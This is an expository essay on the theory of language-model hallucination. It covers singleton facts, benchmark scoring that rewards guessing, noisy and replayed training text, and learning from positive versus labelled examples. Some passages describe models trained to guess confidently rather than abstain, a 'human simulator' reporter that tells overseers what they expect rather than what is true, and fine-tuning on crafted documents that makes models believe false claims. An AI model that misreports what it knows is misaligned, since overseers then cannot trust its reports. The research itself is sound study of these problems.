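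Arbitrary facts can also defeat generation in the limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers only collections of languages that can be put in a numbered list, and the possible combinations of birthdays for infinitely many people can't be listed this way. Whenever a generator names a date for someone who hasn't appeared in the text, an adversary can choose a different birthday for that person.

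The absence of negative examples is therefore only one cause of false statements. Another is a model that can't represent the distinction it needs. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. The OpenAI paper gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't distinguish the two prompts. If the prompts are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible completions, the model is wrong half the time, even with unlimited labelled data.

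Something similar may explain invented references. Most publications appear in many places, such as their authors' web pages and other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be singletons, yet language models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues accept that the singleton rate doesn't explain this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. This is plausible, but it means a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Models can also copy falsehoods from their training data, a possibility the theorems exclude by assumption.

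### Repeating facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before, on 10,000 records from a film database. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate was only about half the singleton rate, but this is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

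Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, and again found more hallucination where more facts appeared only once. In one experiment, with T5-Small, about 28% of the facts appeared only once. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those examples and less calibrated overall. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

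In two GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design of most current chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, but repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. In the two T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final hallucination rate.

These mixed results don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound. A model has to be miscalibrated to hallucinate less often than the singleton rate, but miscalibration can also make it hallucinate more. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation between the three quantities varied with the model and the data, so they tested only its general direction. Their experiments support the claim that one-off facts cause hallucination in small models with artificial data. They are weaker evidence that repeating facts is a remedy, and repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

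The finding raises a question about deduplication, the common practice of removing repeated passages from training data, because removing them can leave only one instance of a fact that had appeared several times. But developers deduplicate to stop models from memorising passages instead of learning general rules, and Miao and Kearns leave open whether repetition would harm abilities such as arithmetic.

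### Abstaining

Neither Kalai and Vempala nor the OpenAI researchers conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The OpenAI paper describes a system that would never hallucinate because it would answer only with a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem implies that such a system must be poorly calibrated as a model of text, because people write about many things that are not in its database.

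Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent falsehoods. A sentence like "I don't know Zdan's birthday" reflects what its writer didn't know. A calibrated model learns to produce such sentences as often as writers do, and that frequency has no particular connection to the gaps in the model's own training data. In the table of four models, the one that abstains about every unseen person avoids errors only because it abstains far more often than the writers of the text do.

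A model that is not calibrated in this sense can still represent its uncertainty. It may assign a probability of 1/365 to each possible birthday of an unseen person and, for that reason, give no date. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect well-behaved models to be poorly calibrated as predictors of text, as a result of the training that follows pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues argue that those stages haven't fully succeeded because developers choose between models by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there an honest refusal could score below an answer with factual errors.

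The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost four times as many errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect

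q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive exactly when q > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 75% sure.

Such penalties are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state how answers will be scored, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer otherwise. When the instructions for SimpleQA stated that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and overtook o4-mini, answering 21.8% of questions correctly compared with o4-mini's 20.2%.

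They also tested whether stated scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without stated rules, the safeguard reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The safeguard improved scores for all four models under every stated rule, including when errors carried no penalty. In that case, though, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the comparison also involves a change of method.

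Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points. They would have done better by declining every question, even though the instructions included the scoring rule. Clear scoring can therefore reveal overconfidence without correcting it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

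*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and guessing separately. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In October 2026, what the firm calls the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm also reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

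Artificial Analysis calculates these percentages by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, a total that includes partial answers and refusals. They therefore don't measure the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 95% of questions right and the rest wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that gets 5% right and declines the rest has a rate of 0. A model's rate can even rise when it learns to answer a question it used to refuse, because the same number of errors is divided by a smaller total.

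The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly but makes more than three times as many errors, so which model looks better depends on how much harm an error does.

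The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a positive net score when the firm launched the benchmark in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Leading models have since improved a great deal, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. With Gemini 4 Carbon's figures, answering one more question would raise its overall score on average only if the answer had more than about a 58% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to create this kind of incentive, although the benchmark applies the penalty in the scoring and the exact threshold shifts with a model's other answers.

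## Training text that contains falsehoods and leaves out truths

Most of the results so far assume that the examples contain no falsehoods and eventually include every truth. Text collected from the web meets neither condition, and some of it now comes from language models. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study how far the examples can depart from these conditions before learning fails. They show that generation can still succeed when the examples contain many errors and omissions, though even a few can make identification fail.

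### A few false statements

Suppose an adversary may insert any finite number of false statements into a text without telling the learner how many or which ones. Each statement appears only once, so the adversary can't repeat a falsehood forever. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, proved that generation in the limit is still possible for every countable collection.

In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) give a short proof that also covers finitely many omissions. For each candidate, they add to the list every set made by inserting finitely many statements and removing finitely many others. The longer list is still countable, and the flawed text contains every member of one added set, K′, and nothing else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator therefore eventually produces only unseen members of K′. All the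 false members of K′ come from the text, so once they have appeared, every unseen member is true.

For example, suppose K is the set of multiples of 5 and the text falsely includes 1,001. The generator described earlier for progressions with a few extra numbers treats 1,001 as one of the extras and goes on to produce multiples of 5, without ever determining whether 1,001 belongs to K.

Identification can fail with two candidates. Suppose the lamp was lit either every day or on even days only. If the text is clean, the learner can guess "even days" until an odd day appears. If the text may contain any finite number of falsehoods, the locking argument shows that no learner succeeds. A learner that can identify "every day" must settle on it permanently after some finite sequence of days. The adversary presents that sequence, then all the remaining even days. This is a valid text for "even days"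 with finitely many falsehoods, but the learner keeps guessing "every day". The same argument works whenever one candidate lies inside another. It doesn't apply if the learner knows a limit on the number of falsehoods. If the limit is ten, the learner can guess "even days" until an eleventh odd day appears.

A single falsehood can also prevent a learner from naming any candidate that is certain to lie inside K. In an example adapted from Mehrotra and colleagues, the lamp was off on either day 1 or day 2 and lit on every other day. If the text lists every day as lit, the statement for day 1 or day 2 is false, but the learner can't tell which. Either candidate might include the false statement, so neither is safe to name, although a generator can safely output any day from day 3 onwards.

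Falsehoods can also remove guarantees about how many examples are enough. Suppose a house has n lamps, where n is unknown. Exactly one lamp is broken and never lit, and the others are lit every day. With a clean text, one example such as "lamp 3 was lit on day 1" is enough, because the generator can continue with lamp 3 on every later day. If one statement may be false, the text can mention each of the n lamps once, and any of them might be the broken one. The generator has to wait until some lamp has come up twice, which can take n + 1 examples. Since n can be any size, no number fixed in advance is enough.

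Raman and Raman proved that one falsehood can have this effect. Aaron Li and Ian Zhang (2026) showed in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* that allowing more falsehoods doesn't rule out any further collections. If some fixed number of examples is enough when one statement may be false, then some larger number is enough when up to a hundred may be false.

Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* that one falsehood can make generation itself impossible for some collections too large to fit on even an infinite list. Their construction can be described with two lamps and a signal. If the signal is true, lamp A was lit every day from some day on. If it is false, lamp B was lit every day. The lamps may otherwise have been on or off in any pattern. With a clean text, the generator can say that lamp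 B was lit on one day after another until the signal appears, then say that lamp A was lit on later and later days. If the text may contain one false signal or omit a true one, the generator can't use the signal to tell which lamp to choose.

The adversary can then present days for lamp A until the generator names a new one. It permanently excludes that day, presents the next day for lamp B, and repeats. If the generator eventually stops naming new days for lamp A, the adversary presents all the later days for lamp A and no more for lamp B, so any new day the generator names for lamp B is false. If the generator never stops, every day for lamp B eventually appears, and the generator is wrong infinitely often. Bai and colleagues also show that for every number i, some collection allows generation with i false statements but not with i + 1.

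### Falsehoods that never stop

New falsehoods keep appearing on the web as the amount of text grows. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore let the text contain infinitely many falsehoods and look at the share of false statements among the first n examples. If this share tends to zero as n grows, generation is still possible for every countable collection, even if the text also omits infinitely many truths.

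The method gives each candidate an error allowance. Candidate 1 may disagree with a quarter of the examples, candidate 2 with an eighth, candidate 3 with a sixteenth, and so on. A candidate that exceeds its allowance moves down a priority list. K eventually stays within its allowance, because its share of false examples tends to zero, so from some point on only finitely many candidates rank above it. Those candidates also stay within their allowances. Together, all the allowances add up to

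1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2,

so at least half of the examples belong to K and to every candidate ranked above it. These candidates therefore have infinitely many statements in common. The generator goes down the priority list and includes as many candidates as it can while their intersection remains infinite. It then outputs an unseen statement from that intersection, which eventually always lies inside K.

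Generation can fail even for a finite collection if the share of falsehoods need not tend to zero. Suppose the lamp was off on one unknown day of the week and lit on the other six, but the text lists every day in order as one when the lamp was lit. About one statement in seven is then false, whichever day of the week the lamp was off. The generator must name at least one day of the week infinitely often, and if the lamp was off on that day, its errors never stop. So no generator can succeed on all seven candidates if up to 15% of the statements in the text may be false.

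With six candidates, the same error rate would not prevent generation. Each candidate that fits the text disagrees with at most 15% of it, so six of them disagree with at most 90% between them. At least 10% of the text belongs to all six, which leaves infinitely many safe statements. Mehrotra and colleagues prove more generally that, for countable collections, generation is possible at a given error rate exactly when every finite group of candidates that could all fit the same text has infinitely many statements in common.

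The share of falsehoods on the web probably doesn't approach zero as text accumulates, so the constant-rate case seems more realistic. The arrangement of the errors then matters as much as their number. In the example with seven candidates, the text fits all seven equally well.

It takes fewer falsehoods to limit a generator's breadth than to prevent it from being correct. A generator can still achieve any density possible on a clean text if the text contains finitely many falsehoods, but infinitely many can reduce its coverage to almost nothing, however rare they are. Suppose the lamp was lit either every day or only on days that are powers of 10. The text lists mostly powers of 10, with the remaining days inserted at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the lamp was lit every day, this is a clean text in an unusual order. If it was lit only on powers of 10, the share of false statements tends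 to zero. A generator that eventually stops making errors in both cases must end up generating only powers of 10, so its density is 0 if the lamp was lit every day.

This text relies on presenting extremely late days very early. Mehrotra and colleagues also study texts in which the nth example, if true, must be among the first Mn truths for some fixed M. If the share of falsehoods also tends to zero, a generator can achieve a density of nearly 1/(2M) on every countable collection. They compare this restriction to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easier material before harder material.

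### Truths that never appear

A text with no falsehoods can still leave out infinitely many truths. Kleinberg and Wei prove that generation is still possible for every countable collection, as long as the text presents infinitely many truths. The earlier bound of α/2 on coverage, for a text that presents only a share α of the truths, relies on this.

Their basic method goes through the candidates that fit the examples, in order, and intersects as many as it can while keeping the intersection infinite. Any candidate before K that lacks a statement in the text eventually drops out. The remaining ones and K all contain the whole text, so their intersection is infinite. The generator therefore includes K in its intersection, and all its outputs are true. For example, suppose the lamp was off on exactly one day, which was odd, and the text lists only even days. A generator can keep naming even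 days, but the learner can't name a candidate that is sure to lie inside K, because it has no evidence about which odd day the lamp was off.

Omissions make exact identification impossible in many simple cases. If the text lists only even days, the lamp may have been lit on even days only, or it may have been lit every day and the text leaves out half the truths. Kleinberg and Wei therefore ask the learner to settle on a set that contains everything in the text and lies inside K, which makes "even days" a correct answer in both cases. They characterise the collections for which a learner can always do this, and prove that removing finitely many statements from the domain does not change whether a learner can do it for a given collection.

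Ordinary identification, by contrast, can depend on a single statement. Suppose we add the sentence "the lamp has gone out for good" to the original lamp example. It is true in every finite world and false in the infinite one, so every world becomes identifiable, as it did when the caretaker had to report at least one "off" day. If the text may leave that sentence out, the worlds are no longer all identifiable.

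### A model's own outputs as data

Language models may train on web text that earlier models generated. This can reduce their quality, an effect researchers call model collapse. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a simplified version of this problem, in which the adversary may present any of the generator's earlier outputs as an example, including the false ones.

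This replay does no harm when a fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate. The generator can repeat the first example until that many distinct examples have arrived. The first example is true, because the generator hadn't yet produced anything for the adversary to replay. While the generator only repeats that example, the adversary has no falsehood to replay.

Generation in the limit also remains possible for every countable collection. The generator ignores any example it has already output, and it avoids outputting statements it may need as evidence. Suppose the candidates are "even days" and "every day". Day 1 distinguishes them, so the generator never outputs day 1. If day 1 later appears in the text, it must be a genuine example, and the generator can rule out "even days".

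When the text is clean, every countable collection has a guarantee that depends on K but not on the order of the text. Replay removes this guarantee. In an example from Racca and colleagues, again translated into lamps, world n has lamp A lit only on days 1 to n and lamp B lit every day. In the infinite world, lamp A was lit every day and lamp B was never lit.

Suppose the generator is guaranteed to be right in the infinite world after d examples. The adversary presents lamp A on days 1 to d, and the generator must then name later days for lamp A. The adversary feeds each output back as the next example. The resulting sequence fits both the infinite world and world d, but in world d every example after the first d is a falsehood that came from the generator. The number of distinct examples eventually passes whatever number the generator needs in world d, yet the generator is still wrong.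 For generation in the limit, the adversary would eventually have to present statements about lamp B, which would expose the error.

Naming a candidate that is contained in K is harder still under replay. Racca and colleagues show that it can be impossible even for a finite collection. Li and Zhang, while building their library GenLimitLib, found an example with only three candidates on which every deterministic learner fails.

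Racca and colleagues compare their methods to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. The comparison is useful, but the generator in their proof has a perfect record of its own outputs. A developer that can watermark its own model's text may still be unable to recognise text from other companies' models. In the theory, false statements from those models count as ordinary falsehoods, so the guarantees for replay don't cover them.

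### How falsehoods can help

In these formal models, a false statement carries no useful information. In real documents, a false claim is evidence about the claims around it, because writers vary in reliability. A reader who sees "the moon landing was a hoax" may expect the same writer to say the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that language models learn to represent truth partly because it helps them make such predictions.

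They looked for clustering in a corpus of news articles in which annotators had judged whether each mentioned event happened. Of the mentions the annotators were certain about, about 2.1% referred to events that didn't happen. If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both refer to such events about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about 0.09%, roughly double. This is only indirect evidence about false claims, since a true sentence such as "the talks did not take place" also mentions an event that didn't happen.

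Their main evidence comes from a toy model. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are very many possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't check the first attribute can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80% every time. A model that checks can give it nearly 100% after a correct first attribute and spread its probability widely after an incorrect one. On average, checking improves the prediction by

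−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, which is 0.72 bits for ρ = 0.8 and reaches its maximum of one bit at ρ = 0.5.

Ravfogel and colleagues show how a one-layer transformer can do this check. The layer retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the one it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel out, leaving a shorter vector. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges whatever remains, including the prediction for the second attribute. The model therefore becomes more confident after a true statement. The rescaling also makes true and false statements linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary in the space of the model's internal states can divide them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no such boundary exists at the first attribute.

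Ravfogel and colleagues found that the toy model learns in two phases. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, but took much longer to separate true statements from false ones. In pretrained language models, they found that false statements earlier in a prompt influenced later predictions, as the hypothesis implies.

Surprisingly for a theory of positive examples, the simplest version of the toy model learned to separate true from false even when every training example was true. The subtraction still produces a mismatch when the model later processes a wrong attribute. But the separation disappeared when Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the part of the model that decides which earlier words to use. With only true examples, the first attribute doesn't help to predict the second, so the model learned to ignore it. When some examples were false, the model kept using the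 first attribute because it improved the prediction.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers a related hypothesis. A model may group writers with shared features into personas, some more truthful than others, and then predict how such a writer would treat a new subject. Ravfogel and colleagues give the formal style of an encyclopedia and the casual style of social media posts as examples of cues to these personas. Their toy model has no differences of style, so a model can also learn to separate true from false without them.

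### Text that denies a claim

Negated sentences could give a learner the same information as labels if it learns from them correctly. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that language models often don't. They fine-tuned models on documents that described a claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true.

One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-metre gold medal in 2024. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the fine-tuned models also used the claim in their reasoning. When asked who would win a race between Sheeran and someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, they answered that Sheeran would win easily. The effect persisted when the denial was repeated many times, and when the documents were presented as fiction or as the work of an unreliable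 source. Adding a specific correction, such as the name of the real winner, helped more, but the models still affirmed the six false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

The kind of denial seems to matter. In a small informal follow-up posted in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, gabeorosan found that the sentence "The document below is false" had little effect on models. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, made them much less likely to adopt its claim. gabeorosan suggests that models respond better to framings that resemble text they have already seen. Another explanation, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, is that pretraining data may contain so many things labelled "fake news" that models learn not to treat such labels as reliable.

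These experiments used fine-tuning on documents written for the purpose, so they don't show how models learn from denials in ordinary pretraining data. But if the same thing happens there, an article that refutes a rumour may act as another positive example of it. A corpus could then mislead a model even if every sentence in it is true.

### Truth and what careful writers assert

Even a model that learns perfectly from careful writers may learn what they assert instead of what is true. Suppose several observers record each night whether a lamp in a window across a valley is lit. When the moon is full, its reflection in the window looks just like the lamp, so they all write "lit" whether it is or not. Let T be the set of nights when the lamp was lit, and W the set of nights when the observers say it was. Every night they record as lit is in W, but some of the full-moon nights are not in T,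 so the records fit W better than T.

Asking the same observers to label the entries wouldn't help, because they would label those full-moon entries as true. An informant in Gold's sense always gives the right label, so providing one would require more knowledge than the people who write and check the training data have.

A few such mistakes by the observers don't affect generation, because the unseen members of W are all true. But full moons recur, so a generator that has learned W will keep producing false entries for new ones. A generator that also treats T as a possibility can limit its output to nights on which T and W agree. It then avoids the error by producing no entries for full moons, but it still hasn't learned when the lamp was lit.

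The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described a similar problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault from the system's internal state. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reads the answer from the system's representation of the vault. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the camera footage would say. Both fit every training example in which people can tell what is happening, but they give different answers if a thief has placed a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera.

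One reply is that a learner should prefer the simpler explanation, as Horning's learner does. T may well be simpler, because the rule for W must describe both the lamp and the effect of moonlight on the observers. But a language model needs to represent W anyway to predict what the observers write, including their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center also considered penalising complicated reporters, but objected that an advanced system might represent the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge would be more complicated than simulating a person.

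Another reply is that shared errors eventually conflict with other facts. If observers recorded that the lamp was lit, but the recorded amount of oil in it didn't change, a model could infer that they were wrong. This can correct an error that has consequences elsewhere in the text, if writers report those consequences accurately, but it can't correct an isolated error. The tendency of true statements to occur together doesn't help with isolated errors either, because careful writers make their shared mistakes in the middle of otherwise accurate text, which makes the mistakes look true.

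A model's internal states may distinguish truth from common belief even when its answers don't. The experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues don't establish this, because they define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with its subject. By that definition, a mistake that every writer made would count as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also report that earlier studies looked for directions in a model's internal states that separate true statements from false ones. These directions are most reliable for common, simple facts, but they can shift when a sentence contains a negation or pick up peculiarities of the data used to find them. A better test would need claims that careful writers get wrong and the researchers know to be false. Such claims are hard to collect because researchers mostly rely on the same writers.

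## Judging truth with and without labelled falsehoods

A second program might catch the falsehoods a model produces. Such a detector reads a text of K and must eventually give the right answer on whether G, the set of everything the model might output, lies inside K. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable collection has a detector that works for every G exactly when a learner can identify the collection, so detection from true statements alone requires tell-tales.

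### Turning a learner into a detector and back

Suppose a learner can identify the collection. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements of the domain and rejects G if any of them belongs to G but not to the learner's current guess. Otherwise it approves G. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector rejects G only if it has found a falsehood in G. If G contains falsehoods, the detector finds the first one in the domain once t is large enough.

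Conversely, a detector can be used to build a learner. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and discards those that lack one of the examples seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were a model's output, and names the first one the detector accepts. K eventually passes both tests for good. A candidate before K that lacks some truth fails the first test once that truth appears. Positive examples can never rule out a candidate that strictly contains K, but the detector eventually rejects it for good because it includes a falsehood. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner settles on K.

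We can also see the failure directly in the original lamp worlds. Suppose the model asserts that the lamp was lit on every day, so that G contains every statement. The adversary from Gold's theorem now repeats the statement for each day until the detector rejects G, then moves on to the next day. If the detector never rejects G during one of these repetitions, say at day 7, then K is world 7, and the detector keeps accepting a model that asserts infinitely many falsehoods. If the detector always rejects G eventually, then the lamp was lit every day, and the detector rejects a model that asserts only truths infinitely many times.

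A generator can therefore be free of errors even though no detector can confirm it. Suppose the lamp was lit every day except at most one, and a generator has settled on claiming that it was lit every day after day 100. The adversary lists the days in order but withholds one day after day 100. Each time the detector rejects the generator's claim, the adversary reveals the withheld day and withholds a later one. If the detector never stops rejecting, every day is eventually listed, so the lamp was lit every day and the detector keeps rejecting a generator that makes no errors. If the detector stops rejecting, the last withheld day is never listed, so the lamp was off that day and the detector accepts a false claim.

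The difficulty comes from judging infinitely many claims at once. A detector that calls each claim false until it appears in the text is eventually right about each one, but there may never be a time when it is right about all of them.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a collection that contains, for every i, the set of multiples of i. They state that this collection has no detector, which is a mistake, although it doesn't affect the theorem. The collection has tell-tales, so a detector can compare G with the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor. If K is the set of even numbers, that divisor eventually settles on 2. If G is the set of multiples of 3, the detector then finds that 3 belongs to G but isn't even. If G is the set of multiples of 4, the detector finds nothing to reject, because every member of G is even.

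### What an informant adds

With an informant, a learner can identify every countable collection by always naming the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. K always agrees with them. Each wrong candidate before K differs from K on some statement, and that statement's label eventually rules the candidate out, whether the candidate is too large or too small. If K is number z on the list, the learner changes its guess at most z − 1 times.

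Kalavasis and colleagues use negative examples to restore breadth. With these examples, every countable collection can be identified in the limit, which is enough for exact breadth. In the fading-lamp example, a generator that saw only true statements had to keep returning to powers of 10. With labels, a single statement marked false shows that the lamp faded. If the lamp never faded, the generator offers every day from the start.

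Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that identification from labelled random examples can reach an exponential rate. The reason is simple if every statement in the domain has a positive chance of being drawn. For each wrong candidate before K, some statement exposes it. Let p be the smallest chance, among these candidates, that one draw does so. After n draws, the probability of a wrong guess is at most

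(z − 1) · (1 − p)ⁿ.

From positive examples alone, the guaranteed rate fell just short of exponential, and only collections with tell-tales had one.

A detector could use the labels in the same way, by identifying K and comparing G with it. Karbasi and colleagues use a simpler method in their proof. Their detector approves G until it receives a statement in G labelled "false", and rejects G from then on. The informant eventually labels every falsehood, so the detector will eventually reject G if G contains one.

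This detector uses neither the candidates nor the true statements, and it never generalises. Suppose the lamp was lit on days 1 to 7, and a model asserts this and also that the lamp was lit on day 1,000. A learner that knows the lamp worlds can reject the claim about day 1,000 once it sees day 8 labelled false. The waiting detector approves the model until it sees the label for day 1,000, which may come after a billion others. The theorem guarantees that a detector with complete labels eventually rejects a model that produces falsehoods, but it does not show whether a detector can judge a claim that nobody has labelled.

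Whether labels help a learner judge unlabelled claims depends on the candidates. In the lamp worlds, one claim labelled false is enough to work out the truth about every later day, but knowing that a date is wrong for one person's birthday doesn't help the learner work out anyone else's.

Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong. The possibility of a single wrong label can rule it out even with only two candidates, "every day" and "every day but day 5". Suppose the informant labels every statement true but may have made one mistake. Both candidates fit these labels, so we can't tell whether a model that asserts every day is wrong about day 5. More data can't help, because only the label for day 5 distinguishes the candidates, and that label may be the mistake. If different raters labelled day 5 repeatedly, and each was independently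 right more than half the time, a majority vote would settle it. Raters who share a mistaken belief are not independent in this way.

### Counterexamples to wrong guesses

An informant labels every statement as true or false, which no real source does. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys what a learner can do when it sees every truth but only some of the falsehoods. Which falsehoods the learner sees matters more than how many it sees.

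Takeshi Shinohara proved that a fixed number of arbitrary labelled falsehoods doesn't help the learner, provided that every candidate leaves out at least that many statements. Suppose the domain also contains statements about a second lamp that was never lit. An adversary who must supply a hundred labelled falsehoods can choose only statements about the second lamp, and the learner still can't find out whether the first lamp went out.

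A helpful teacher, by contrast, can make the task too easy. Two chosen falsehoods let a learner identify any set K that a program can list, because the teacher can choose falsehoods whose numbers encode a description of K, which the learner then decodes instead of learning K. To discourage this, researchers allowed other falsehoods to appear beside the chosen ones, so the learner may be unable to tell which ones encode the description. Each additional chosen falsehood then makes more collections learnable, and allowing any finite number is as good as having an informant.

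Random falsehoods can also be more informative than arbitrary ones. Suppose all but finitely many of the falsehoods concern one subject, and knowing that subject is enough to identify K. If we assume that a random draw has probability zero of landing in any particular finite set, a single random falsehood reveals the subject with probability one. An adversary would instead pick one of the exceptions, which doesn't reveal the subject.

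In Jain and Kinber's own model, whenever the learner's guess contains a falsehood, the learner receives one such falsehood as a counterexample. This is enough to identify every collection whose candidates can be put in a numbered list, with a membership test for each. The learner goes through the list and keeps each guess until it receives a counterexample or the text presents a truth that the guess lacks. One of these eventually happens for every wrong guess. Because the learner drops a guess after one counterexample, it needs at most one labelled falsehood for each candidate before K.

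In the lamp example, the learner first guesses "every day". If it always receives the earliest counterexample, then in world 7 it is told that day 8 is false, and it changes its guess once, to world 7. If the counterexample can be any falsehood, such as day 1,000,001, the learner knows only that the lamp went out at some earlier time. It still succeeds, but there is no limit, fixed in advance, on how many times it may change its guess.

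A learner can need fewer changes of guess with counterexamples than with complete labels, because a counterexample addresses its current mistake, while an informant may take a long time to reach the decisive statement. Jain and Kinber found collections that a learner can identify with n − 1 changes of guess from counterexamples but that may require 2ⁿ − 2 from an informant. For n = 10, that is 9 changes compared with 1,022. When a collection's candidates have no membership test, though, counterexamples are sometimes not enough and the learner needs the full set of labels.

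The counterexample may come after any finite delay. *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, by Jain and Kinber, also shows that the learner can do without it if someone tells it that its guess contains a falsehood. But whoever does so must judge whether the guess, which may be infinite, lies inside K. This is the detection problem again, and the detector in the proof by Karbasi and colleagues has the same role. A checker who can only judge single statements could go through the guess one member at a time. This search would eventually find any falsehood, which would still be useful as a late counterexample, but it would never end if there were none.

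The range of claims a checker can refute also matters. In one variant, the learner receives a counterexample only if it comes earlier in the domain than the latest true statement seen so far. Such a checker is useless for the lamp. In world 7, the false claims begin at day 8 and the text never goes beyond day 7, so the learner never receives a counterexample. If all the candidates are infinite, the restriction does no harm, because the text eventually includes a true statement that comes later than any given falsehood. A checker who can refute only claims within the range the text has covered therefore helps to the extent that this range keeps growing.

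### Asking about single statements

Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced a model in which a generator may ask at each step whether one statement of its choice belongs to K. A learner that can ask such questions can go through every statement in order and get the same labels an informant would provide, so it can identify every countable collection.

A limited number of questions is much weaker than an unlimited number. Bai and colleagues prove that if a generator can succeed in the limit with some fixed number of questions, it can also succeed with none. It can answer the questions itself, treating each statement as false until it appears in the text and redoing its calculations whenever an answer changes. Because there are only finitely many answers, all of them are eventually correct. If the questions never stop, some recent answer may always still be wrong.

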